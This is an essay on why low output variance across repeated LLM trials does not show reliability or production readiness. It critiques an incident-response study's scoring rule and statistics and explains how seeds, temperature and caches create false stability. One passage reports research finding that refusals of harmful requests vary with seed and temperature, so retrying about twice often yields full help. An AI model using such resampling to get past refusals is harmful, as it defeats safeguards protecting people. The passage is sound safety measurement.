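# What near-zero output variance across trials does and does not show about the reliability of sampled LLM outputs

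## What repeated trials of a language model measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. For a given input, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end token or the output reaches a length limit. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different outputs. To measure how much the outputs vary, developers and researchers run the model several times on one input and compare the results. When the results hardly differ, they often conclude that the system is reliable, and sometimes that it is ready for customers.

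A trial is one complete run, from an input to one recorded output. For an agent (a model that calls tools and works through several steps), a trial includes every step.

The model produces a raw number y for each token, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by giving token i the probability e^(y_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(y_j/T) over all tokens j. T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable token. At zero the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In theory the output should then be the same in every trial (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), but in practice it often isn't. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a single token differs between two runs, everything after it may differ too, since each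 new token depends on the earlier ones. Twenty steps with two possible tokens each allow about a million different outputs.

Repeated trials measure only how widely a model's outputs spread for one input, under particular settings, at a particular time. This spread is called output variance.

### Text, meaning and score

How much the outputs differ depends on whether one compares their text, meaning or score. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the scoring rule gives 1 to any output that contains the word "Canberra" and 0 to any other.

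| Trial | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra. | 1 |
| 2 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 1 |
| 3 | It's Canberra, though many people guess Sydney. | 1 |
| 4 | Sydney. Canberra is only where the High Court sits. | 1 |

No two texts are identical. Trials 1 to 3 give the same answer and trial 4 contradicts them, yet all the scores are 1. Score variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, (1/n) Σ(s_i − s̄)², so it is zero exactly when all the scores are equal, even if the outputs differ. A developer who keeps only the last column would therefore see no variation across the trials.

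Identical texts have the same meaning in the same context, and they get the same score if the scoring rule is deterministic, which a second language model acting as judge may not be. Outputs can also get identical scores when their texts and meanings differ.

Researchers have measures for each level. For text and answers, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of questions on which all ten runs gave the same string, and the share on which all ten gave the same multiple-choice answer after a parser extracted it. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o, an older model, gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions at temperature zero, but the same full text for none. For meaning, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports the average similarity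 across all 435 pairs of 30 answers to the same prompt. The similarity comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. This measure is sensible but coarse, because two sentences that differ by one "not" can have very similar embeddings.

Current commercial models also show this gap between levels. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, had models judge whether public documents on blood glucose meters met a regulatory item, and return a label, a reason and quoted evidence. Each model received each of 70 prompts five times in one day. With gemini-3.6-flash, through Google's Gemini API, the full text differed on 52 of the 70 prompts and the label on none. A report could therefore correctly describe the same 350 outputs as varying on 74% of prompts or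 on none. With claude-opus-5-5, through Anthropic's API, the text differed on all 70 prompts, the cited passages on 23 and the label on 11. For one device, that model returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

### Why people want low variance

Variation between runs matters in that last case because an expert checking the model's preliminary assessment would start from a different recommendation depending on which run they saw.

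There are also practical reasons to want repeatable output. A bug that appears in one run out of twenty is hard to isolate, and Gond and colleagues list debugging and integration testing among the uses that need repeatability. Unit tests that expect an exact string fail at random when the output varies, and so do parsers that rely on a fixed format. If a laboratory can't reproduce its own experimental result, a second laboratory can't either. On audit and change control, Suzuki points out that when outputs vary from run to run, a single difference after an update could come from the update or from ordinary variation, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two. Repeatability also matters for equal treatment, since two customers with the same case should get the same decision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that inconsistent approvals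 and denials erode users' trust.

All of these are good reasons, and none of them requires the output to be right. Someone debugging a system, for example, wants the wrong output to recur. Low variance can also be undesirable. Gond and colleagues acknowledge that creative work benefits from variation, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference as a general goal. Some methods also use disagreement between trials as a warning that the model is uncertain, and a setting that forces every trial to agree removes that warning.

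### Five words that people use for one another

Consistency is agreement between trials under the same conditions, whether or not the answer is right. An output is correct if it does what the task requires. If each trial on some input succeeds with probability q, and the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score variance is q(1 − q). This is zero both when every trial succeeds (q = 1) and when every trial fails (q = 0), so zero variance alone does not show that the outputs are correct.

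*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) describes a test in which three models each received the same table of gene statistics ten times, with a request for the top 20 genes from a borderline group. A standard statistics program supplied the reference list. Each model returned the same set in all ten runs, so run-to-run consistency could not show which model agreed best with the reference. Agreement, measured as the number of shared genes divided by the number of genes in either set, was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5.

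NIST, the US standards institute, defines robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, a definition it takes from an international standard. Consistency, by contrast, is measured under fixed conditions. Riasat gave Gemini 3, which was perfect on both counts above, two near-equivalent wordings of a request on the same borderline group. Each wording gave highly stable results on its own, but the model picked almost entirely different genes under the two wordings (an overlap of 0.08). The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the shift may be a fair reading of the instructions.

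In software engineering, reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. For a system that answers separate requests, a number of requests, or "demands", replaces the time. The operational profile describes the environment as a distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to LLMs.

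Let π(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and f(x) the probability that the system fails the stated requirement on x. The failure probability per demand is then

p = Σ π(x) f(x), summed over all demands x,

and if the next n demands are independent draws from the profile, the probability that all of them succeed is

R(n) = (1 − p)^n.

If the probability of failure per demand is p = 0.01, a single demand succeeds 99% of the time, but a hundred in a row all succeed only 37% of the time. With p = 0.001, a hundred in a row all succeed about 90% of the time.

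Repeated trials on one input x can estimate f(x), a single term in the sum, but only if somebody checks the outputs against the requirement. If x makes up 1% of real use and the system never fails on it, p could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, and more trials on x won't narrow that range.

A user's mix of tasks can affect reliability as much as the model does. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites GPT-4o scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension tests. If we treat these scores as success probabilities for illustration, a user whose tasks are 90% the easier kind and 10% the harder kind has an 87% success rate per task and a 26% chance of ten successes in a row. With the opposite mix, the same model has a 59% success rate per task and about a 0.5% chance of ten successes in a row.

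The formula (1 − p)^n assumes independence, so it is a rough guide for long-running agents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict theirs to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because an agent with memory can carry a mistake from one task into the next. Zhao notes that 2,000 linked responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

Not everyone uses "reliability" this way. *GardenBench* (2026) uses it to mean that a model gives the same response to the same prompt on different days. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) ties it to agreement across paraphrases, and reports that the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong when the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics for it. All of these are reasonable to measure, but a reader who sees "highly reliable" in a report on consistency will probably take it to mean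 "rarely fails", and the report may have no evidence for that.

Production readiness is a judgement that there is enough evidence to show that a system's failure rate, and the harm its failures do, are acceptable in the intended use. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a version of a customer-support model is accepted for billing disputes only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. This criterion specifies the users, the unit, the severity and the strength of evidence. Readiness differs from reliability because it also depends on the consequences of failure. A system that fails once in ten thousand demands may be unfit for use if that one failure deletes a customer's records. Errors in one draft out of five may be acceptable if an editor rewrites every draft. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) similarly distinguishes readiness from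 capability, and calls for evidence on compliance and governance as well as test results.

### The inference and its five premises

With the terms in place, the common argument is easy to write out. "The outputs hardly varied over our trials, so the system is reliable." As it stands the conclusion doesn't follow. It needs five premises:

1. **The recorded score registers the differences that matter.** The Canberra rule didn't.
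2. **The stability belongs to the system and not to the test settings.** Greedy decoding, or a random generator that starts from the same number each time, can make trials agree that would otherwise differ.
3. **The repeated output is right.**
4. **There were enough trials.** A failure that strikes once in a hundred runs will stay out of sight in ten runs about nine times out of ten.
5. **The test inputs and conditions stand for those of real use.**

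A developer can often check the first two in an afternoon by reading the raw outputs and the configuration, and the fourth takes only arithmetic. No variance figure, however small, bears on the third and fifth, which require a reference answer and some knowledge of the users. Conditions can also be narrower than they look. In Suzuki's measurements, the labels from gemini-3.8-flash never changed within a day on any of the 70 prompts, but one or two labels, depending on the route, flipped overnight while the model name stayed the same.

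Disagreement between trials is much stronger evidence about correctness than agreement, which can't establish that an answer is right. If a question has one right answer and two trials give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody needs a reference answer to know that.

### A stopped clock and a fixed phrase

In *The Two Clocks*, Lewis Carroll asks which is better, a clock that has stopped or one that loses a minute a day. The stopped clock is exactly right twice a day, while the slow clock is exactly right only about once every two years, because it has to lose twelve hours first. The stopped clock looks better only because "how often is it exactly right?" is a bad scoring rule, a failure of the first premise. If the requirement is to give the time to within five minutes, the slow clock is better. The stopped clock meets that requirement for 20 minutes in every 24 hours,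 so a person who checks it at a random moment gets a wrong time with probability p of about 0.986. The slow clock, if set on Monday morning, meets the requirement until Saturday.

Suppose the clock stopped at eight and the tester checks it at eight each morning. Every trial gives the same correct reading, so neither a stricter scoring rule nor more trials would reveal the fault. Only the fifth premise fails, but that is enough to undermine the conclusion. If the owner also looks at the clock only at eight, the premise holds and the clock is reliable for that owner. Changing the input, in this case the time of day, would expose the fault. A working clock's readings don't vary between trials at the same moment, but they vary widely between different moments. Suzuki checked for similar variation in a fully deterministic system and found that, of 20 questions the system assessed for more than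 one device, 19 received different labels for different devices.

The second case is a program that prints "investigate recent changes" whenever an engineer reports an outage. Its output variance is zero in text, meaning and score. The program has no temperature or seed, so the stability is a property of the system, and you can learn more by reading its one line of code than by running any number of trials. It is also robust in a narrow sense, since no rewording of the report changes the output. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) uses the phrase as an example of useless advice. Under that study's scoring rule, the program would score 0.40 out of 1 in every trial.

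Whether the program is reliable depends on the requirement. If it must name the action that ends the outage, p is 1 or close to it, and R(n) is close to zero for any n. If it must never print a command that makes the outage worse, p is 0, and the program will meet the requirement for as long as the computer runs.

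## A study that reported zero variance in 116 trials

The phrase "investigate recent changes" comes from a study by Drammeh, who simulated one outage and repeatedly gave it to a small language model, either in a single call or in a chain of three calls. The chain got the same quality score in all 116 trials, and Drammeh concluded from this that the chain was ready for production. That conclusion holds only if the score reflects the differences that matter, and Drammeh published the scoring rule in enough detail for a reader to check by hand whether it does.

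### One outage, three conditions

The study used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (very few by current standards) and 4-bit weights. The temperature was 0.7, at which outputs normally vary. The configuration set the seed, the number that initializes the random number generator, to 42.

In the simulated incident, version 2.4.0 of a login service has just gone live and 45% of login requests now fail. The service is also using 85% of its available database connections. The previous version, 2.3.0, was stable. The reference answer is to go back to version 2.3.0 and check the settings of the database connection pool.

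In the single-call condition, one prompt requests the cause, a remedy with specific commands, and the risks of that remedy. In the chained condition, the first call diagnoses the cause, the second turns the diagnosis into steps, and the third assesses the risks of those steps. An ordinary program then joins the three texts into a brief. Drammeh calls this a multi-agent system, but explains that each "agent" is one call to the same model with a specialised prompt.

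The remaining condition represents an engineer who reads dashboards by hand, but no engineer took part. A program drew completion times from a normal distribution centered on 120 seconds and recorded no recommendations.

| Condition | Trials | Quality score (mean ± standard deviation) | Actions per trial | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated manual work | 116 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.00 | 120.39 s |
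| One call | 115 | 0.403 ± 0.023 | 2.01 | 41.61 s |
| Three chained calls | 116 | 0.692 ± 0.000 | 3.00 | 40.31 s |

The middle row has 115 trials because Drammeh left out one run that took 4,009 seconds.

Drammeh concludes from the last row, in the November 2025 abstract, that the chained systems show zero quality variance, "making them production-ready". Drammeh argues that a provider could sign a service-level agreement (a contract that promises customers a minimum quality of service) on the basis of a score of 0.692 ± 0.000, but not 0.403 ± 0.023. Drammeh also estimates that a team with 100 incidents a month would save $70,000 a year, based on the unmeasured assumptions that each incident takes five minutes less to interpret and that outages end 10% sooner.

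Shah (2026) repeats the claim in *AI Agents for Incident Management*, a guide on the website of the software company Augment Code. Shah notes that teams need stable recommendations during incidents, and cites the study for the view that multi-agent design is a matter of production readiness.

### How the score works

Drammeh calls the score Decision Quality. For each trial it is

Q = 0.40 V + 0.30 S + 0.30 R,

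where V is validity, S is specificity and R is correctness, each between 0 and 1.

Validity is the share of recommended actions that are technically feasible. An action fails if it contains an impossible value (a processor at 500%), a contradiction, or a malformed command. Drammeh reasonably gave validity the largest weight because an invalid action does more harm in production than a vague one. But every action in every model trial passed, so V was always 1. The first term therefore added 0.40 to every score in both model conditions and contributed no variation.

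The scorer scores specificity by matching patterns. An action gets 1.0 if it contains a version number or a command such as kubectl (the command-line tool for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines). It gets 0.67 if it names a service without a version, 0.33 if it mentions only a general category, and 0 if it is vague. S is the average of these scores over the trial's actions.

For correctness, the scorer counts how many words of the reference answer also occur in the action. The reference is "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool", which is nine words. The share of matching words then falls into a band:

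| Reference words in the action | Share of nine | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 11% or 22% | 0.25 |
| 3 or 4 | 33% or 44% | 0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | 56% or 67% | 0.75 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 78% or more | 1.00 |

R is again the average over the actions.

The 0.692 can be rebuilt from these rules. The paper prints one representative output of the chain, with three actions: roll the service back to v2.3.0 with a kubectl command, verify the database connection pool, and monitor error rates for five minutes. The rollback gets 1.0 for specificity because it has a version number and a command. The database check gets 0.67 because "database" is on the scorer's list of service names, and the monitoring step gets 0. The average specificity is (1.0 + 0.67 + 0)/3 = 0.557, which matches the printed figure.

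The printed correctness of 0.417 doesn't quite match the printed output. It is the average of three marks that add up to 1.25, such as 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The rollback and the database check each contain four of the nine reference words and get 0.50. The monitoring step contains none, because a scorer that splits text at spaces treats "post-rollback" as a different word from "rollback". That gives an average of 0.333 and a total of 0.667. If "rollback" were a separate word, the third mark would be 0.25 and the figures would agree, with a total of 0.400 + 0.167 + 0.125 = 0.692. So either the paper shows a slightly edited output or the scorer counts words a little differently from the published rule.

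An R of 0.417 is low for a system the paper describes as correct. Drammeh defines the 0.50 band as actions that address the symptom but not the cause, and the 0.25 band as actions that are tangentially related. The recommended rollback is the main part of the reference solution, and it falls in the "symptom" band only because the other half of the reference answer is about the database.

### The same marks for opposite advice

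Neither the patterns nor the word count depends on what a sentence means. The table applies the published rule to five outputs, each with a single action. The first and last come from Drammeh's examples, and the other three are invented.

| Output | V | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.850 |
| Do **not** rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.850 |
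| kubectl delete deployment auth-service | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| Return the login service to the previous release | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.574 |
| Investigate recent changes | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.400 |

An instruction not to roll back gets the same score as an instruction to roll back. If 58 of the 116 trials had produced one instruction and the other 58 had produced the opposite in otherwise identical words, the result would still have been 0.692 ± 0.000.

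The third output, a deletion, would take down the login service for the remaining 55% of requests too. It still scores more than the chain's 0.692, because it is a well-formed command and shares the words "deployment" and "auth-service" with the reference answer. The fourth output gives the right remedy in everyday language, but it matches the reference answer only on the word "to" and scores about 0.2 less than the third.

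Drammeh counts a trial as "actionable" if Q is above 0.5, and reports that 100% of chained trials and 1.7% of single-call trials pass. Every trial gets 0.40 for validity, so it needs just over 0.10 from the other two parts to pass. A response with two vague actions passes if one of them contains any version number, because S is then 0.5 and Q is 0.55.

Researchers who study tests call this a problem of construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI, defines it as the question of whether an evaluation measures the construct it is meant to measure. Here the construct is whether an engineer could end the outage by following the advice, but the scorer measures shared vocabulary. The two often go together. A response that names the right service and version is more likely to help than "check logs", and I don't think anyone would choose the single call's typical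 output over the chain's. So the difference in means probably reflects a real difference between the texts. The zero variance is much weaker evidence, because it depends on every harmful change altering the score, and adding a "not" doesn't alter it.

Coarse scoring can produce zero variance on any task, as the Canberra rule did, because all outputs in the same bin get the same score. If the output only has to name version 2.3.0, a pass-or-fail check for that string is the right measure, and a finer score would add noise. But coarse scoring is a problem when outputs with very different consequences share a bin, as the rollback and its negation do here.

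The prompts also give the chain an advantage. The second call's prompt includes instructions to give version numbers and specific commands, with kubectl and systemctl as examples, and both are in the scorer's pattern list. The single-call prompt also includes an instruction to give specific commands, but has no examples and no mention of version numbers. Part of the gap between 0.403 and 0.692 may therefore come from how closely each prompt matches the scorer. A single call with the second call's wording would have separated that effect from the effect of chaining, but the study has no such condition.

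### What the tables imply

The simulated manual condition also has zero variance, scoring 0.000 in all 116 trials because it outputs nothing. (Strictly, its validity is zero feasible actions divided by zero actions, which is undefined, so the 0.000 is a convention.) Zero variance is therefore not enough to support a service-level agreement.

The single call, which Drammeh describes as inconsistent, was almost as repeatable as the chain. No model trial could score below 0.400, and only two of the 115 trials scored above 0.5. If those two scored about 0.58 and the other 113 scored exactly 0.400, the mean would be 0.403 and the standard deviation 0.023, which match the printed values. Rounding allows perhaps one more trial slightly above 0.400, but not many.

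So the single call got the same score in about 98% of trials, and its variance came from the two trials in which it scored higher. Without those two, its result would have been 0.400 ± 0.000, and by the paper's reasoning it would also have been fit for a service-level agreement, even though it gave vague advice such as "investigate recent changes".

The headline ratios also depend on those two trials. Drammeh reports an 80-fold gain in specificity (0.557 against 0.007) and a 140-fold gain in correctness (0.417 against 0.003). Both denominators are close to zero and come almost entirely from the two trials. If those trials had scored 0.400 like the rest, the ratios would have been infinite. The plain differences, 0.55 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, are more informative.

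The paper reports a Cohen's d of 42.6 between the manual condition and the chain, but d is undefined for this comparison. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Both standard deviations are zero here, so d would be 0.692 divided by 0. The reported t statistic of −320.8 has the same problem. A d of 42.6 corresponds to a pooled standard deviation of about 0.0163, which is the result of pooling zero with the single call's 0.023. The paper may therefore have used the standard deviation of the single call, which isn't part of this comparison.

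The overall F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, doesn't match either. The paper gives 18,472, but the printed means and standard deviations imply about 79,000. None of these errors changes which condition scored highest, but they suggest that nobody checked the statistics against the table, which matters because the paper's main claim rests on a standard deviation.

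### The limitations and the checklist

Much of this criticism is already in the paper. Drammeh acknowledges that all trials used one scenario, that the manual times are simulated, that the model is small, and that the prompts, temperature and seed were fixed. Drammeh also warns that a recommendation can match the scoring keywords and still be wrong for the situation, such as a rollback during peak traffic without a gradual migration. Drammeh even describes the study as theoretical.

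It also has a checklist for anyone who wants to use such a system in production:

- validate it on three to five types of incident from one's own domain;
- have five to ten site reliability engineers (the people who keep online services running) evaluate the outputs;
- test it with the language model that will actually be in use;
- connect it to the organisation's monitoring tools;
- define when to hand over to a human, for example when the quality score is below 0.5.

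Drammeh also suggests a two-to-four-week pilot in which the system logs its recommendations but nobody executes them, and recommends human approval throughout. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the abstract, because a system that still needs all of these steps isn't production-ready.

The last item on the checklist is flawed in practice because correctness is the overlap with a known solution, which nobody has during a live outage. A live score could include only validity and specificity, so it would send vague advice to a human but let through specific advice that is wrong.

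Drammeh planned a second phase for early 2026, with at least five types of incident, larger models, and 10 to 15 engineers who would rate 50 trials without knowing which condition each came from. The ratings would test what *Measurement to Meaning* calls criterion validity, which is agreement with a standard that people already trust. They would be the most useful addition, since engineers would notice a "not" that changed an output's meaning. The revised paper of January 2026 still lists all of this as future work, along with a three-to-six-month deployment planned for later in the year.

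### Where the exact zero could come from

Drammeh attributes the zero variance to the design of the chain, arguing that the orchestration is deterministic and that the result should therefore persist with larger models. But only the program that joins the texts is deterministic. Each of the three calls samples its tokens at temperature 0.7, so chaining them adds sources of variation. The second call's input also includes the first call's output, so a change in the diagnosis can carry over into the remedy.

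Rounding doesn't explain the zero variance either. If one action in one of the 116 trials had moved to the next correctness band, that trial's score would have changed by 0.025, and the table would show a standard deviation of 0.002.

A reused seed could explain the zero variance. If the software reset the random generator to 42 before every call, each trial would repeat the same draws and, ideally, produce the same text. Drammeh lists the seed under the configuration of the evaluator, the program that runs the trials, but doesn't specify whether the evaluator passed it to the model with each call. The single-call condition is some evidence against this explanation, because the same seed should also have made those trials identical, and two of them came out differently.

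The coarse bands could have hidden differences between texts, but to produce zero variance they would have had to do so in all 116 trials. If each trial had an independent 95% chance of landing on 0.692, the chance of all 116 doing so would be about 0.3%. With a 99% chance per trial, it would be 31%. The bands alone can therefore explain the zero variance only if the outputs were already very similar.

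Fixed fallback text could also explain the repeated scores. Programs that call a language model often contain a prepared answer to use when the call fails or the program can't find a list of actions in the reply, and a model as small as TinyLlama often produces replies that are hard to parse. If the program had one prepared answer with three actions for the chain and another with two vague actions for the single call, that would explain why both conditions repeated their scores so closely.

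Two details fit with that. In the prompts as printed, only the third call is told that the previous version was 2.3.0, yet the second call writes a remedy that includes that version number. Three calls in sequence also took slightly less time than one. Both details could have other explanations. The model could have counted down from 2.4.0, or the paper may have shortened the prompts, and the chained calls may have taken less time because they wrote shorter replies. Drammeh doesn't describe any fallback text and recommends adding fallback mechanisms before production use, which suggests that the test system had none.

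The paper doesn't establish which of these explanations is right, because it prints one representative output per condition and doesn't report how many different texts the 116 trials produced. Drammeh points readers to a GitHub repository for the code, the scorer and the trial data, and counting the distinct texts in that data would narrow the possibilities. Many different texts with the same score would point to the bands. If all 116 trials produced the same text, that would point to the seed or to a prepared answer, and a rerun with a different seed on each trial could distinguish between those two.

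## How temperature and random seeds set the spread of outputs

The second premise of the inference is that the stability comes from the system and not from the test settings. This premise is false if the trials reused a seed, which is one possible cause of Drammeh's equal scores. It can also be false if they used a low temperature, a shortened list of candidate tokens or a cache, because all of these settings can make outputs more alike without changing the model.

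### From three scores to ten identical trials

At temperature T, softmax gives token i, with raw score y_i, a probability p_i proportional to e^(y_i/T), so the probabilities depend only on T and the gaps between scores. A token that scores g points higher than another is e^(g/T) times as probable, so halving the temperature squares that ratio.

Suppose three tokens have the scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the top token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, and at 0.2 it is 148 times as probable. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a ten-token output, with these same three scores at every step.

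| Temperature | Top token | Second | Third | One trial takes the top token all ten times | Ten trials all do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.7% | 2 in 10^18 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7.4% | 5 in 10^12 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 93% | 51% |

Every row of the table uses the same model, but a developer who runs ten trials gets ten identical texts about half the time at temperature 0.2 and almost never at 1.0.

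The same arithmetic applies to Drammeh's test, which used a temperature of 0.7. For 116 texts to have an even chance of all matching, the model would have to give a single text a probability of 0.994. If the text were 100 tokens long, each token would need a probability of about 0.99994 on average. A model as small as TinyLlama is unlikely to assign probabilities that high. So if the texts matched, and not just the scores, ordinary sampling with fresh seeds is a poor explanation.

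In real outputs, the gaps between token scores vary from one token to the next. If the top two scores are 2 and 1.9, a temperature of 0.2 still gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. A low temperature therefore makes trials agree only where one token scores clearly higher than the rest.

Most software can also shorten the list of tokens before it draws. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the software discards the rest and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. With a top-p of 0.9, the example loses its third token at temperature 1, and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.2 the top token alone exceeds 0.9, so it is the only one left, and every trial gives the same text. The configuration file still lists a temperature above zero, which could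 lead a reader to take ten matching outputs for ten random draws. (Some programs truncate first and apply the temperature afterwards, in which case two tokens survive.)

### What happens to answers as the temperature rises

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) had open models answer each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten runs gave the same letter. An earlier version of the study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gives detailed results for MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were consistent on an average of 69% of the questions at 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. Three medium models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters,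 were consistent on 87% to 99% of the questions at every temperature.

These averages leave out one small model as an outlier, and two other models have identical rows in the results, probably through a copying error (dropping one of them lowers the averages by about two points at most). Most runs stopped after three tokens, so each answer was close to a single draw, while a longer answer has more places to diverge. The medium models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

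A benchmark average can hide nearly all of this variation. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 25% of the questions, yet its overall accuracy was 52.0%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between runs. Answers that flip from right to wrong cancel answers that flip the other way. Even a model that answered 3,000 questions by coin toss would seem stable to a developer who recorded only the total, because that total would vary by only about 0.9 points from run to run.

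Pinhanez and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on its consistent answers with its overall accuracy. Across models, the correlation on MMLU-Redux was 0.70 at temperature 0.3, but 0.08 at 0.7 and 0.18 at 1.0. Differences in which questions each model answered consistently probably explain much of the drop. At 1.0, Llama-3-8B was consistent on 11% of the questions, presumably the easy ones, and was right on 94% of those, although its overall accuracy was 43%. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 94% of the questions and right on 83% of those, so it scored lower on this measure despite having about twice the overall accuracy. On MedQA, a medical test, however, the correlation stayed between 0.76 and 0.91.

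Refusals also become less stable as the temperature rises. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. On average across the models, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of the requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Some changes at temperature 0 probably came from hardware rounding, and others came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1.0 and occasionally labelled identical texts differently.

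For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single run matched the majority label of all five seeds in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures are slightly inflated because the single run is one of the five votes. The 98.7% is evidence only that a run at temperature 0 predicts other runs at temperature 0, not that a refusal at temperature 0 would hold at 0.7.

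More variation didn't mean more harm in this test. Fully helpful responses were least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because the outputs became less coherent. But variation does help a user who can retry. Across the 20 settings, Larsen found at least one fully helpful response for 454 model-request pairs. For these pairs, the median expected number of tries to get one was two.

Researchers sometimes assume that repeated runs with greedy decoding agree, without measuring whether they do. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compared two sparse models, which use only part of their network for each token, with a dense model, which uses all of it. Each model solved 240 arithmetic problems once with greedy decoding and four times at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The paper reports that greedy decoding gives "perfect consistency for all models", but each model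 had only one greedy run, so consistency could not be measured. Even if repeated greedy runs had matched exactly, the three models would have been right on 5.8%, 11.7% and 30.4% of the problems.

### Seeds and caches

If the software sets the seed once, at the start of an experiment, successive trials use different random numbers and can differ. If it resets the seed before every call, ten trials of the three-score example at temperature 1 will always agree, so they give no more information than one trial.

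Developers can reuse a seed across trials by accident. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, sets its global seed to 0 by default, so results stay consistent between runs even above temperature zero, according to its *Reproducibility* page. A developer who starts a fresh process for each trial, perhaps to keep the trials independent, may therefore get the first draw from seed 0 every time. vLLM doesn't guarantee exact repetition by default, because the scheduling of requests can alter the computation. In an example from *Deterministic Inference*, a guide to a similar program called SGLang, each request at temperature 0.8 has its own seed, and the same seed always gives the same response.

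In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how random seeds affect benchmark scores. They tested four reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, running each question 16 times with each of 16 randomly chosen seeds. For the smallest model, the average score stayed the same after the first run in 37 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average usually kept changing until the last run, so a fixed seed doesn't always produce exact repetition.

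The standard test averaged 64 runs with fresh seeds, and repeating it changed the scores by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores from single runs with different seeds varied much more. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test with 30 questions, the smallest model's single-run scores ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a mean of about 31%. Someone who repeated the test with one fixed seed could therefore report 43.3 ± 0.0 or 20.0 ± 0.0, depending on which seed they happened to choose. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 seeds for nine reasoning models.

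A response cache can also make many trials return the output of a single run, because it stores the output for a request and returns it when the same request arrives again, without rerunning the model. According to CoreWeave's *Response caching* page, a cached response comes back byte for byte even when the request sets a nonzero temperature. CoreWeave leaves this cache off unless a request asks for it. DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, caches calls, and a user who wants a fresh output has to supply a new identifier and a nonzero temperature. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, keeps a separate cache for each repetition of a test, but a user can switch that separation off, and then the repetitions can share one output. Prompt caching, which many model providers offer, stores intermediate results for the input, and the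 software still draws a new output each time.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) shows how much reusing stored outputs can understate the spread of results. In that study, a search program starts from outputs that a model has already produced and tries to improve on them, over 120 tasks. In one set-up, the standard deviation in the number of solved tasks was 0.19 across four repetitions from a single stored set and 2.24, about twelve times as much, across three fresh sets. Reusing stored outputs is still useful for comparing two versions of a program, because both versions start from the same outputs, and the study pairs some of its comparisons for that reason. Fixed seeds are useful for the same purpose and for debugging.

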